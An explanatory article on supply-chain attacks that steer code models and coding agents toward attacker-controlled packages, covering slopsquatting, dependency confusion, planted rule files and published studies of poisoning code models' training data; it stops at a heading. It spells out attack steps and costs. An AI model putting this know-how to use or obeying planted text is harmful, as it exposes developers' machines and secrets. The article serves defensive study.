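# Steering Code Models Toward Attacker-Controlled Packages and Dependencies

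## How a package name becomes running code

A language model that writes a program also chooses the packages the program depends on, by writing their names. An attacker benefits if one of those names leads to software the attacker controls. Exploiting this choice is a recent form of package confusion, a family of attacks in which a person or tool installs the attacker's package instead of the intended one. The victim, or a program working for the victim, fetches the package with an ordinary install command, so the attacker does not have to break into the victim's machine. Most of the steps between the name and the running code are older than language models.

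### Packages, registries and dependencies

A package is code that its author publishes under a name and version number for other programs to use. An install command fetches a package by name from a public service called a package registry. The two largest registries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI (the Python Package Index), for Python. In July 2026, npm held about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026).

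A program's dependencies are the packages it needs to run, and those packages have dependencies of their own. The Python library pandas, which handles tables of data, needs python-dateutil to work with dates, and python-dateutil needs a small package named six. A developer who installs pandas therefore also installs six, usually without knowing it. Here, six is a transitive dependency, a package installed because another package needs it. One command can install dozens of transitive dependencies, and a wrong name anywhere in the chain does as much harm as a wrong name in the command.

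### From the command to the running code

When a developer types `pip install pandas`, pip, Python's standard installer, requests a list of the files PyPI holds under that name. It picks the newest version that suits the machine and downloads it. It then reads the package's list of dependencies, repeats the process for each of them, and copies everything into a folder from which Python loads code. pip identifies the package only by its name and never checks whether it is the one the developer had in mind.

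Whether any downloaded code runs during these steps depends on the package's format. Python packages come either as wheels, which are ready to use, or as source distributions, which the developer's machine must first build. A wheel is a renamed zip file, and Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* explains that pip unpacks it without running any of its code. With a traditional source distribution, pip runs `setup.py`, a file in which the package's author can put any instructions. According to pip's *setup.py*, it does so once to learn the package's dependencies and again to build a wheel. Choosing wheels for the top-level packages gives little protection, because a single transitive dependency available only as source is enough to let its author's code run. pip's *Secure installs* states that, by default, installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". A developer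 can prevent this by telling pip to accept only wheels.

On npm the equivalent is the install script. A package can define commands named `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, which run in that order and, according to npm's *scripts*, can start any executable file, not just JavaScript. For years npm ran these scripts automatically for every package it installed, until version 12 came out in July 2026. Under the new default, described in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), a dependency's install scripts run only if the project has explicitly allowed them. Version 12 also ignores any dependency, direct or transitive, that is listed by Git repository or web address instead of registry name, unless the developer permits it.

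Many older accounts of package attacks assume that installing an npm package runs its scripts. Since version 12, npm has blocked those scripts unless the developer approves them. After an install, npm lists the packages whose scripts it skipped, and one command approves them all. Developers who run that command without reading the list lose the protection the block gave them.

Blocking install scripts also doesn't prevent import-time execution, which happens when a program loads the package with a line such as `import pandas` in Python. Loading a package runs its top-level code, where an attacker can put the harmful part. People install packages to use them, so this may happen within seconds of installation. The `npx` command fetches a package and starts the program inside it in one step, without even that delay.

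A Python package can also run code without a build step by leaving a `.pth` file in Python's folder. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* stresses that code in such a file runs during Python's normal startup even if nobody ever imports the package. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports on releases that ran a credential stealer every time Python started, searching for Azure and GitHub Actions secrets. Whatever the trigger, the code normally runs with the permissions of the person who started it, which on a developer's machine often cover passwords, access tokens and unpublished source code.

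### Who can claim a name

Both registries give a package name to the first person to claim it, and publishing is free. Anyone with an email address can publish, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov notes.

PyPI rarely takes a name away from someone who has registered it. PyPI's *Name Retention* describes a developer who runs a project outside the index and finds that a stranger has already registered its name there. The stranger keeps the name, even if only the outside project is well known. PyPI's administrators do remove malware, as well as packages that are empty or do nothing, which they treat as squatting. They also bar some names from registration for security reasons. Of these rules, only the ban on certain names stops an attacker in advance, because malware is removed only after somebody notices it, and a package with some working function is not squatting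 under PyPI's definition.

npm's rules are similar in effect. Reserving names for later use breaks its terms, but the registry's staff do not go looking for offenders, according to npm's *Dispute Resolution*. npm does turn down some new names because they are too close to existing ones. The author of npm's *New package moniker rules* shows this happening to `json-stream`, and then publishes the same package as `@ceejbot/json-stream`. The part before the slash is a scope, a private namespace that every npm user or organisation receives with its account. Outsiders cannot publish inside it, so a scoped name is much safer from strangers than a plain one, provided that its owner has in fact claimed the scope.

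PyPI now uses an outside service to check whether a new account's email address is disposable, and rejects it if so. PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026) reports that in about a month the check led PyPI to block 62 throwaway domains and stopped more than 120 attempts to use a disposable address at an otherwise valid provider. The check makes it harder to open accounts in bulk, as a malware campaign did in 2024, but it does little against an attacker who wants only one account and has an ordinary address.

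An unregistered package name is useful to an attacker only if someone will try to install it. Early sources of such names included misspellings of popular packages and the names of companies' internal packages (the attack called dependency confusion). Language models have added another source by generating plausible names for packages that don't exist.

### Two names for one package

Wrong package names are more likely in Python because the name a developer installs (the distribution name) can differ from the name that appears in the code (the import name). The two usually match. For example, `pip install numpy` makes `import numpy` work. But this is only a convention among package authors, and PyPI does not enforce it.

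The standard example is an image library with the distribution name Pillow and the import name `PIL`. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, Pillow began as a fork, an independently continued copy, of an older library called PIL, and its developers kept the import name so that existing programs would still work. Other packages supply several import names, and two unrelated packages can supply the same one, because PyPI requires only distribution names to be unique.

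Inferring an install command from an import line is unsafe, and the guide warns against it, because someone else, possibly malicious, may own the distribution that shares the import's name. A person who guesses the install command for an unfamiliar import takes this risk. So does a language model, whose training data contains far more import lines than statements of which package provides them.

The difference between import names and distribution names can also lead researchers to count correct code as a mistake. Churilov removed 26 entries from an earlier list of names that five models all seemed to invent, because the models had written correct import lines for real packages that are distributed under different names.

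### How a model produces a name

A language model writes text in tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted its training data well.

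A code model generates a package name the same way it generates any other word. After `pip install` and a request about image processing, it gives a high probability to the tokens that spell Pillow, because that sequence followed similar text many times in training. For a rarer task, training may not have included such a frequent sequence, and the model instead combines fragments that often occur in names of that sort, such as a file format, a hyphen and a common ending. The result may be a real package or a package hallucination, the name of a package that does not exist in the registry at that moment. The model writes both with the same fluency, and no step checks the registry to tell them apart.

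*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2025) attributes invented package names to randomness in how models generate text. This can only be part of the explanation, because the same study found that many invented names return when the same prompt is run again, and chance alone would produce different ones. For the names that return, the model's weights must favour the wrong answer. Churilov suggests two possible causes. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its import name or a nickname, and models learn the nickname. Models also overapply naming conventions, adding a prefix or scope that is right for some packages to others that never used it. He has not tested either explanation, but both would account for different companies' models inventing the same name.

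A model can look up a package name if the surrounding software gives it a tool such as web search or registry queries. This catches names that nobody has registered, but not names that an attacker has already registered, because those packages do exist in the registry.

### A suggestion and a command

Whether a wrong package name leads to running code depends heavily on who runs the install command. A chatbot only prints text, so a person has to copy the suggestion into a terminal and run it. That person could first check the package's page, age and author, but many do not. Spracklen and colleagues point to deadlines and to "vibe coding", the practice of building software from a model's suggestions without studying the code.

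A coding agent is a model connected to software that carries out its commands. It can edit files, run a program, read the error message and try again. If the program stops because a package is missing, the obvious next step is to install one. The agent can do this within seconds and then rerun the program, which imports whatever was just installed. Depending on its settings, an agent asks the user to approve every command, some commands or none. Real Python advises developers to make agents ask before they install anything. This gives the user a chance to check the package, but a user who has approved forty harmless commands may not look closely at the next one.

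An agent also reads far more than a bare chatbot does, including the project's files, documentation and web pages. Much of this text is written by people the user has never met.

### Three routes to the attacker's package

An attacker can exploit this process by changing what the model learns, using mistakes it already makes, or changing what it reads. These routes differ mainly in what the attacker has to control.

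Training-data poisoning means placing text or code in a model's training data to change what the model later outputs. The attacker needs control over some of that data, such as public code repositories that a model's developer is likely to collect, or a dataset that someone will use for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). The attacker must plant the examples before training and cannot be sure that they will survive filtering or outweigh the legitimate ones. If they do, the model's weights encode a preference for a package whose name the attacker chose, and every copy of the model has that preference.

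Slopsquatting, the registration of a package name because models invent it, requires the least from the attacker. The attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions, collects the packages it names, checks which of them do not exist, and publishes malicious packages under those names. Then the attacker waits for someone else's model to produce the same name. In the threat model that Churilov adopts from Spracklen and colleagues, the attacker has no control over the company that runs the model, does no fine-tuning and has no access to the victim's machine. The attacker needs only a registry account and enough money to pay for the questions. Churilov puts that cost at about $1,160 for a search the size of his own study, which collected nearly 200,000 answers. The attacker can only use names that the registry will accept and that models repeat often enough to reach a victim.

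An attacker can steer a model that has finished training by planting text in something it will read during a task, such as a web page that turns up in its search results, a package's documentation, or a file in the project. Retrieval poisoning means placing text where a model will fetch it while answering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. An attacker who can get a user to adopt a rule file or skill has a more direct route, because a coding agent loads these instruction files at the start of its work and treats them as guidance. Planted text affects only the sessions in which the model reads it, and a planted web page stops working when someone takes it down or the search stops finding it. A chatbot with no search or file access is hard to attack this way because it sees only what its user types or pastes.

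All three routes require the attacker to publish a package, but at different points. With poisoned training data or planted text, the attacker can publish the package first and then steer models toward it. In slopsquatting, models invent a name and the attacker then registers it; anyone who tries to install the package before then gets an error. The routes can also reinforce one another. Spracklen and colleagues warn that someone who registers an invented name can give the package a convincing description, documentation and a code repository. They had human readers in mind, but a model that searches the web before recommending a package may find the same pages.

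## 2016–2022: typosquatting and dependency confusion on npm and PyPI

Long before language models wrote code, early attacks relied on people installing the wrong package after mistyping or misremembering a name. In a 2016 bachelor thesis, Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, measured how many machines an attacker could reach through such mistakes.

### Misspelled names

Typosquatting means registering a likely misspelling of a real package's name. Tschacher uploaded harmless packages under 214 such names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, an algorithm produced 166 of the names by listing every possible typo of two chosen names, and Tschacher picked the rest by guessing how people misspell. Each package contained a small program that sent basic facts about the machine to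 a university server and showed the user a link to an explanation, though hardly anyone opened it.

Between early November 2015 and late January 2016, the program ran 45,334 times on 17,289 machines. *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) lists 15,221 internet addresses for PyPI, 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm. Edge suggests that the gap may reflect the registries' popularity or their users' habits. Help Net Security reports that about half of the installs had administrator rights, while Edge gives 43%. These totals show how many machines an attacker could reach, but measuring how often people mistype would also require a count of the correct installs.

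Tschacher's program also searched the command history of Linux and other Unix machines for other wrong names that users had tried to install. Many of these were plausible names rather than misspellings, such as `urllib2`, a module that came with Python itself, and `scikit`, a shortened form of scikit-learn. Tschacher registered some of the harvested names in a second phase, and Edge reports that they worked well. PyPI's operators later asked him to remove the history search.

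Tschacher found no malicious typosquats in use at the time, only a few packages that warned users about their typing. The first large malicious campaign on npm was discovered in August 2017. A user called hacktask had published about 40 packages with names close to popular ones. They sent the installing machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access tokens, to an outside server. The most successful was `crossenv`, an imitation of `cross-env`, with 679 downloads in under two weeks, but npm estimated that people had installed it at most 50 times. Most of the downloads came from mirrors, servers that automatically copy everything on the registry, and hacktask had published 16 versions for them to copy. Any public package gets 30 to 40 downloads this way, so a raw download count is a poor measure of how many victims an attack had.

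### Kinds of confusion

Typing errors explain only part of package confusion. In *Beyond Typosquatting*, Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) collected 1,232 documented attacks from 2016 onward and sorted them into 13 categories by how the attacker's package name resembled the real one. Five researchers independently labelled the same samples, revising the categories until they almost always agreed, and then divided up the remaining cases.

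| Category | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix or suffix augmentation | Adds a term | `dateutil` to `python3-dateutil` |
| Sequence reordering | Swaps the parts | `python-nmap` to `nmap-python` |
| Delimiter modification | Adds, removes or swaps punctuation | `active-support` to `activesupport` |
| Grammatical substitution | Uses another form of a word | `serialize` to `serializes` |
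| Scope confusion | Turns a scoped name into a plain one | `@cicada/render` to `cicada-render` |
| Semantic substitution | Uses a term with the same meaning | `bz2file` to `bzip` |
| Asemantic substitution | Uses a familiar term with another meaning | `discord.js` to `discord.app` |
| Homophonic similarity | Keeps the sound, changes the spelling | `uglify-js` to `uglyfi.js` |
| Simplification | Drops a part | `urllib3` to `urllib` |
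| Alternate spelling | Uses a regional spelling | `colorama` to `colourama` |
| Homographic replacement | Uses a character that looks similar | `django` to `diango` |
| One-step edit | Adds, drops, replaces or swaps a character | `express` to `experss` |
| Familiar term abuse | Uses a known brand or technology, with no particular package as target | `applogger-ruby` |

Neupane and colleagues classified an attack as a one-step edit, the classic typo, only where no more specific category fitted. They put 82% of the attacks in the eleven categories above it in the table and interpret these as confusion about meaning. Most of the attacks in those categories came from a single RubyGems campaign that changed the punctuation in 722 names. They give the share without that campaign as 43%, but this doesn't fit their other numbers. 82% of 1,232 attacks is about 1,010, and removing 722 leaves roughly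 288 of 510, or 56%. The 43% looks like the share of the remaining attacks that fell outside the eleven categories. On either figure, a defence that detects only typos would miss a large part of the attacks.

In a more recent count, the security company Sonatype found that only 9% of 4,309 malicious packages relied on misspellings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation*. The rest used plausible variants, such as a name that sounds like a plugin or helper for a known project.

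Neupane and colleagues also searched npm for pairs in which a little-used package had a name easily confused with a popular one. Their rules, which left out one-step edits, flagged 360,333 pairs. Many such names are innocent, because developers copy packages or choose similar names by chance, so a registry can't simply remove every package whose name resembles another.

### The same name in two places

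Twelve of the thirteen categories cover names that differ from the target's name, and the last has no target. In 2020 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that an attacker can also use the target's exact name. In his method, dependency confusion, the attacker registers the name of a company's internal package on a public registry so that the company's install tools fetch the public copy.

Large companies write packages for their own use and keep them on a private registry. A project's dependency list mixes these with public packages. SecurityWeek's *Software Dependencies Exposed Microsoft, Apple to High-Impact Attacks* explains that the list doesn't always specify where each package should come from. Nobody outside the company has a reason to register the internal names on the public registry, so they are usually available there.

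Birsan started with PayPal. Duo's *Keeping dependencies straight in the software supply chain* recounts how he and another researcher, Justin Gardner, read an internal PayPal application's `package.json`, the file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies. Some of the names in it did not exist on npm, and Birsan published packages under those names. When a PayPal machine installed one, the package sent him the machine's name, the username and the folder. He hid this data in DNS queries, the lookups that turn web addresses into numerical ones, because company networks are less likely to block them.

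Birsan then looked for other companies' internal package names. The best source was the JavaScript that companies send to visitors' browsers, because build tools often copy the contents of `package.json` into it by accident. File paths and lines that load packages also contained names. He found others on GitHub, in internal packages that companies had published by mistake, and in forum posts. In the second half of 2020 he collected hundreds of JavaScript package names that nobody had claimed on npm.

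### Why the higher version wins

When a company adds its private registry to pip with the option `--extra-index-url`, pip searches both that registry and PyPI. According to pip's manual, the sources have no order of priority, and pip checks them all and takes the best match by version number. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change this behaviour, describes how the installer lists every matching file from every source, drops files that fail a hash check (if the project specifies hashes) or don't suit the machine, and picks the best remaining version, wherever it came from.

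Suppose a company's private registry holds version 1.4.2 of an internal package, X, and an attacker publishes a package with the same name on PyPI. On a machine where X is not yet installed, the result depends on the project's version requirement and the version number the attacker chose.

| The project asks for | Attacker's version | What pip installs |
|---|---|---|
| X, any version | 99.0.0 | The attacker's package |
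| X, 1.4 or higher | 99.0.0 | The attacker's package |
| X, below 2 | 99.0.0 | The company's package |
| X, below 2 | 1.99.0 | The attacker's package |
| X, exactly 1.4.2 | 99.0.0 | The company's package |
| X, exactly 1.4.2 | 1.4.2 | Either one |
| X, exactly 1.4.2, with the file's hash | 1.4.2 | The company's package |

In the sixth row, pip treats two files with the same name and version as interchangeable, so pinning the version number helps only against an attacker who doesn't know it. The hash in the last row is computed from the file's contents, so it distinguishes the attacker's file from the real one.

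Preferring the newest version is normally sensible, since new versions fix faults in old ones. Birsan tested high version numbers, and Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* reports that they raised his success rate further. pip normally leaves an installed package alone unless the user asks for an upgrade, so machines that install everything afresh, as many automated build servers do, are the most exposed.

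npm doesn't search several registries for one name. The weakness there lies in how companies set it up. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) warns about private registries that merge their own list of a package's versions with the public list, which recreates the contest between version numbers. It also warns about projects with no registry setting. On a machine without that setting, npm goes straight to the public registry, where the attacker's package is the only one with that name.

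Birsan's packages ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Yelp, Tesla and Uber. About 75% of the reports came from npm packages, which SecurityWeek attributes to JavaScript names being easier to find. For Ruby, he identified internal packages at eight organisations and got into four of them. Every target had agreed to security testing through a public bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, or a private agreement. Microsoft paid him $40,000, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify paid $30,000 each, which adds up to the $130,000 total that Duo reports.

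Each report came from code that had already run on a company's machine, which makes it much stronger evidence than a download count. No developer had mistyped a package name, and Birsan had needed no password or network access. TechBeacon's *Lesson from supply chain attacks* quotes a count of more than 275 new npm packages that copycats named after companies' internal components within a week.

### PyTorch's nightly builds

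In December 2022, a dependency confusion attack reached users of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily versions with the newest changes, needed a package named `torchtriton` that PyTorch kept on its own package index. Users installed packages from both that index and PyPI, where nobody had registered the name `torchtriton` before the attack.

Someone registered it and uploaded a malicious copy. Anyone who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received that copy. According to PyTorch (2022), it contained a program that collected the machine's name, the username, environment variables, the user's SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. The program sent all of this in encrypted DNS queries. It ran when code imported the package as `triton`. PyTorch did not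 do this by default, so some people who installed the package may never have run the program. Users of the stable releases were not affected.

PyTorch wrote that PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes. pip's manual describes no such ranking, so pip more likely chose the malicious copy because it had a higher version number. PyTorch replaced the dependency with `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that no one could repeat the attack. The malicious copy had already sent files from victims' machines. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) notes that the uploader claimed to have had no harmful intent and to have deleted the data.

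### Limits on names

Tschacher recommended that registries stop running code at installation, block likely typos in advance and search their server logs for names that people request by mistake. npm and PyPI both acted sooner on package names than npm did on install scripts, which it did not block by default until 2026.

In December 2017 npm began rejecting new package names that differ from an existing name only in punctuation. Since `react-native` exists, nobody can now register `reactnative` or `react_native`. The rule would have stopped `crossenv`, but not `mongose`, another of hacktask's packages, which dropped a letter from `mongoose`.

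PyPI also rejects names that are too similar to existing ones. In the forum thread *PyPI – Package name "too similar" to an existing project*, the developer who started it had tried to publish a small search tool as `multisearch` and could not work out which project it resembled. Since 2025, PyPI has automatically flagged possible typosquats when someone creates a project, according to PyPI (2025).

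Since 2017, LWN reports, PyPI has blocked new packages named after modules in Python's standard library, which addresses one kind of mistake that Tschacher found in users' command histories. In *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, users discuss another name that nobody could register, even though no package on PyPI used it. PyPI's public interfaces did not reveal the ban, so a name that looks free may not be available to an attacker.

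npm often keeps control of a name by publishing a security-holding package, an empty placeholder that takes the place of removed malware. A developer who later installs the package by its old name gets the placeholder, which npm typically gives the version number `0.0.1-security`. The protection need not be permanent. The notice on one name from hacktask's campaign, npm's *Security holding package*, invites anyone who wants the name to ask for it.

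Scopes prevent some confusion without the need to compare names. Packagist, the PHP registry, puts the publisher's name and a slash before every package name. Boggiano (2016), in *Typo Squatting and Packagist*, quotes Tschacher's thesis in support of this design. If a user misspells the part after the slash, the install fails instead of fetching a stranger's package. Attackers can still exploit a misspelled publisher name, or a scoped name that someone remembers without its scope. Neupane and colleagues labelled about 200 of the attacks they studied as scope confusion, largely because of one campaign that imitated packages for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

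### Settings for sources

GitHub advises companies to guard against dependency confusion by putting their internal packages in a scope and claiming that scope on the public registry, even if they publish nothing there. It also advises them to add a setting to each project that ties the scope to the private registry. If a machine lacks the setting, npm looks for the package on the public registry, finds nothing and stops with an error. GitHub urges companies not to ignore such errors. It also warns them not to let a private registry fall back on the public one after they delete an internal package, since an attacker could then take over the old name.

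Microsoft changed the default in Azure Artifacts, its service for hosting private packages. According to *Changes to Azure Artifacts Upstream Behavior* (2021), the service now blocks new public versions of any package for which a customer already has an internal version, unless the customer allows them. Microsoft told reporters that the underlying problem was a design flaw in package managers that users had to fix by changing their settings.

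Python's developers tried to fix dependency confusion for all users. Under Stufft's proposal, PEP 708, pip would have stopped with an error when it found the same package name on two registries, unless the registries had declared that both copies belonged to the same project. The plan needed cooperation from registries, installers and package authors, which it never got. PyPI added a field for the declarations, but only 13 of roughly 880 entries pointed to another package index, and most of the others pointed to source code. *Proposal: Withdraw/reject PEP 708* records that the official responsible for the decision rejected the plan in April 2026 because neither pip nor its newer rival uv had adopted it. uv instead lets users rank their package sources, and pip's developers plan to offer the same. pip's manual still calls `--extra-index-url` unsafe for private packages.

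### From people's mistakes to models' suggestions

When a model writes an install command, the installer still relies on the package name alone, and the registry still gives that name to whoever claims it first. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) lists typos, errors in copied tutorials, and names invented by models as sources of wrong package names.

Tschacher had to either guess misspellings of package names or find them in users' command histories, and Birsan had to find internal package names that companies had leaked. An attacker who targets a model needs neither a typo nor a leak. A registry check that compares new names with popular ones won't flag a name that resembles none of them, and a company's settings for its internal packages don't help when the model recommends a public one.

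## 2020–2024: laboratory attacks that changed what code models suggest

Developers of code models collect much of their training data from public repositories, where anyone can publish. From 2020 onwards, researchers tested whether an attacker could plant examples in that data to control what a model later suggests. In early experiments on language models, they promoted insecure settings, consumer products and a web address, but no packages. In a 2021 study, researchers promoted a fake library, but in an older kind of recommendation software that did not use a language model.

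### How planted examples change a prediction

During training, a program compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that follows in the training text, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely in that context. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the alternatives become less likely.

The penalty for each token is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 4.6 for a token given a 1% probability and 0.1 for one given 90%. Unlikely tokens therefore change the weights more than expected ones. This applies equally to legitimate and planted examples, so the first few planted examples of an unfamiliar suggestion have a strong effect and later ones add less.

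A model uses the same weights for all similar contexts, so what it learns from a planted file also affects its suggestions in programs the attacker has never seen.

### Insecure settings in code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked autocompleters, which suggest how to continue a line of code as a programmer types. They called the suggestion chosen by the attacker the "bait" and the kind of code where it should appear the "trigger". In one attack, the trigger was a line where the programmer chooses a mode for AES, a common encryption method. The bait was ECB, a mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which reveals patterns in the data. The other baits were SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections, and a setting that makes password-based encryption too easy to break.

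Schuster and colleagues trained two autocompleters on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other copied the design of Pythia, a model that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. They made the poisoned files by inserting a trigger line that ended in the bait into ordinary files from the same repositories. An untargeted attack, meant to affect every user, used 800 of these files for each bait. For ECB and SSLv3, they added another 800 files with normal uses of the same module so the model would still predict the normal uses correctly.

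A targeted attack was meant to affect only one project, company or developer. Some of the planted files contained a feature typical of the target, such as a copyright notice or a line importing the project's own module, followed by the bait. The others had no such feature and showed the secure choice. The attack on GPT-2 used 3,000 files of each kind.

The results below show how often the bait was the autocompleter's top suggestion before and after data poisoning, in which the attacker can add files to the training data but can't modify the model directly.

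| Model and bait | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, in the target's files | Targeted attack, in other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0% to 100% | 0% to 49.5% | 0% to 22% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% to 90.5% | 3.3% to 46.3% | 3.7% to 25% |
| GPT-2, weak password setting | 0.6% to 77.4% | 0% to 37.7% | 0.3% to 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0% to 39.5% | 0% to 96.7% | 0% to 11.7% |

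Several attacks raised the bait from under 3% of top suggestions to over 40%. The targeted attacks on GPT-2 were imprecise, because the bait also became the top suggestion in about a quarter of other files. Schuster and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the finished GPT-2 model on the poisoned files instead, which requires access to the model. With this method, the bait was almost never the top suggestion outside the target.

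The untargeted attacks on GPT-2 shared a single model, so one training run can teach a model several baits. Data poisoning did not reduce the autocompleters' accuracy on ordinary code, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

Getting the files into the training data also looked feasible. Developers often choose training repositories by their stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. About 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the 5,000 most popular for Python. Anyone with several accounts can add stars, and some services sell them.

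Schuster and colleagues also tested two methods of finding poisoned files by their effect on the model's internal activity. Even with some of the attacker's files as a guide, these methods wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of the clean files. Removing the least active parts of the model and retraining it on clean code worked better. This eliminated nearly all cases in which GPT-2 ranked the attacker's bait as its top suggestion, but fewer in Pythia. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary code by up to 2.3 percentage points in GPT-2 and 6.9 in Pythia.

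In this attack, the insecure code is visible in the training files, where a scanner can find it. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) showed that models also learn bait from comments and documentation inside code files. In their TrojanPuzzle attack, part of the bait never appears in the poisoned files, and the model fills it in from the developer's code. With 0.2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, a small model produced the insecure code at least once in ten tries for 20% of the test prompts, compared with about 41% when the poisoned files contained the whole bait. Both percentages come from an easier test than Schuster and colleagues' count of top suggestions.

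Attackers have less need to hide the bait when it is a package name, because scanners that look for insecure code are not designed to flag imports of unfamiliar packages.

### Fake projects and library recommenders

The closest precursor to an attack on package choice was a study of library recommenders, which suggest further libraries for a software project. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Nguyen, Ruscio and colleagues, 2021) tested two of them, LibRec and CrossRec. Both look for projects that use similar libraries and suggest what those projects use. They represent each project as a row of ones and zeros that records which libraries it includes, and they do not read or write code.

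Di Sipio, a member of the team, describes the attack in detail in *Conceptualization and Development of ML-based Recommender Systems for Software Engineering*. The researchers started with 1,200 real Java projects that used 13,497 libraries in total. They then added fake projects. Each listed one library that the attacker wanted to promote and that no real project used, along with three to ten popular libraries that made the fake project resemble a real one.

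The researchers then gave the recommenders half of each test project's libraries and asked them to suggest more. Without the fake projects, neither program could have suggested the attacker's library. In one typical setting, with fake projects equal to 5% of the total, LibRec put it among its top ten suggestions for 27% of test projects. With 10%, it did so for 42%. In a comparable setting, CrossRec's figure rose from 21% to 46%.

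The highest rates were 67% for LibRec and 53% for CrossRec, counting the top fifteen suggestions. The LibRec maximum is less certain than the rest because some of Di Sipio's LibRec results are identical for 5% and 10% fake projects, and one set matches CrossRec's exactly, which suggests copying errors. The results that don't repeat still show a clear effect. The attack changed the recommenders' success at suggesting useful libraries by less than 3%.

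Much of the same team later explained why a few fake projects can have such a large effect. *Dealing with Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems for Third-party Libraries* (Nguyen, Rubei and colleagues, 2023) found that 10,212 of the 13,497 libraries in that collection appear in only one project. An attacker who adds 60 fake projects, or 5%, therefore makes the planted library more common than at least three quarters of the real ones.

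They also ran CrossRec on a larger collection of 5,200 projects. It recommended a connector for MySQL databases to 1,065 projects, although only 97 had it among the libraries the researchers had hidden. It never recommended `simple-jndi`, which seven projects needed. How often CrossRec recommended a library had a correlation of 0.976 with how often the library appeared in the training data. A recommender like this favours common libraries, and an attacker can make a library common by inventing projects that use it.

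The researchers added the fake projects directly to the data and never uploaded them to GitHub. An attacker would have to get such projects past whatever filter the recommender's developers use, such as a minimum number of stars. Di Sipio also notes that adding a Java library to a project is only a first step, because the attacker still needs the developer to call the library's functions. In Python, by contrast, importing a package runs its top-level code.

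In a companion study, *Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Di Sipio and colleagues attacked three programs that suggest individual function calls, and all three were vulnerable. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a survey, reports that two of them recommended false calls to a considerable number of projects even when only 10% of their training data was manipulated.

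### A web address and a choice of brand

Two later experiments showed that large language models can also learn an attacker's preference from examples. For *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) used the service that let OpenAI customers fine-tune GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. They wrote five questions whose answers would include a web address, such as how to use a download tool, and had GPT-4 produce more. In the resulting 35 examples, they changed the start of every web address to point to a site of their choice. OpenAI's filter for harmful training data let the examples through.

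They then asked the fine-tuned model programming questions, such as how to download and unzip a file in Python, and it inserted the chosen address in three of four tries. With so few tries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to almost 100%. Still, the result shows that a few dozen examples can make a strong model write a specific address into code for questions it had not seen in training.

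All 35 examples served the attacker's purpose, whereas poison in a shared dataset is mixed with ordinary material. In another test, closer to that situation, Pelrine and colleagues mixed negative answers about a politician into 2,269 ordinary examples and then asked the model 20 questions about her. With 15 negative examples, the share of negative answers rose from 5% to 30%, and with 30 examples it reached 100%.

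Fine-tuning is the last stage of a model's training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the first stage, pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which (about 100 million) were poisoned.

In one of their attacks, Zhang and colleagues tried to make models prefer certain products. They made 50 pairs of competitors, such as HP and Epson printers, and randomly picked a winner for each pair. They then wrote 50 questions about each pair, put 40 into the training data with answers that favoured the winner, and kept ten for testing. After pre-training, they gave the models ordinary alignment training to make them helpful and safe, first fine-tuning them on good answers and then training them on pairs of better and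 worse answers.

After both steps, the poisoned models still favoured the chosen products more often than clean models did on the test questions. This behaviour needed no secret trigger phrase, so it could affect anyone who asked for such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues also found that an attack could survive with only 0.001% of the data poisoned, but they tested that share only on an attack that made models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show how little poisoned data would change a preference.

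The product test was also easier than making a model choose a package, because the question named both competitors and the researchers compared the probabilities of two prewritten answers. A developer usually describes a task and leaves the model to come up with a package name.

### A package name as the target

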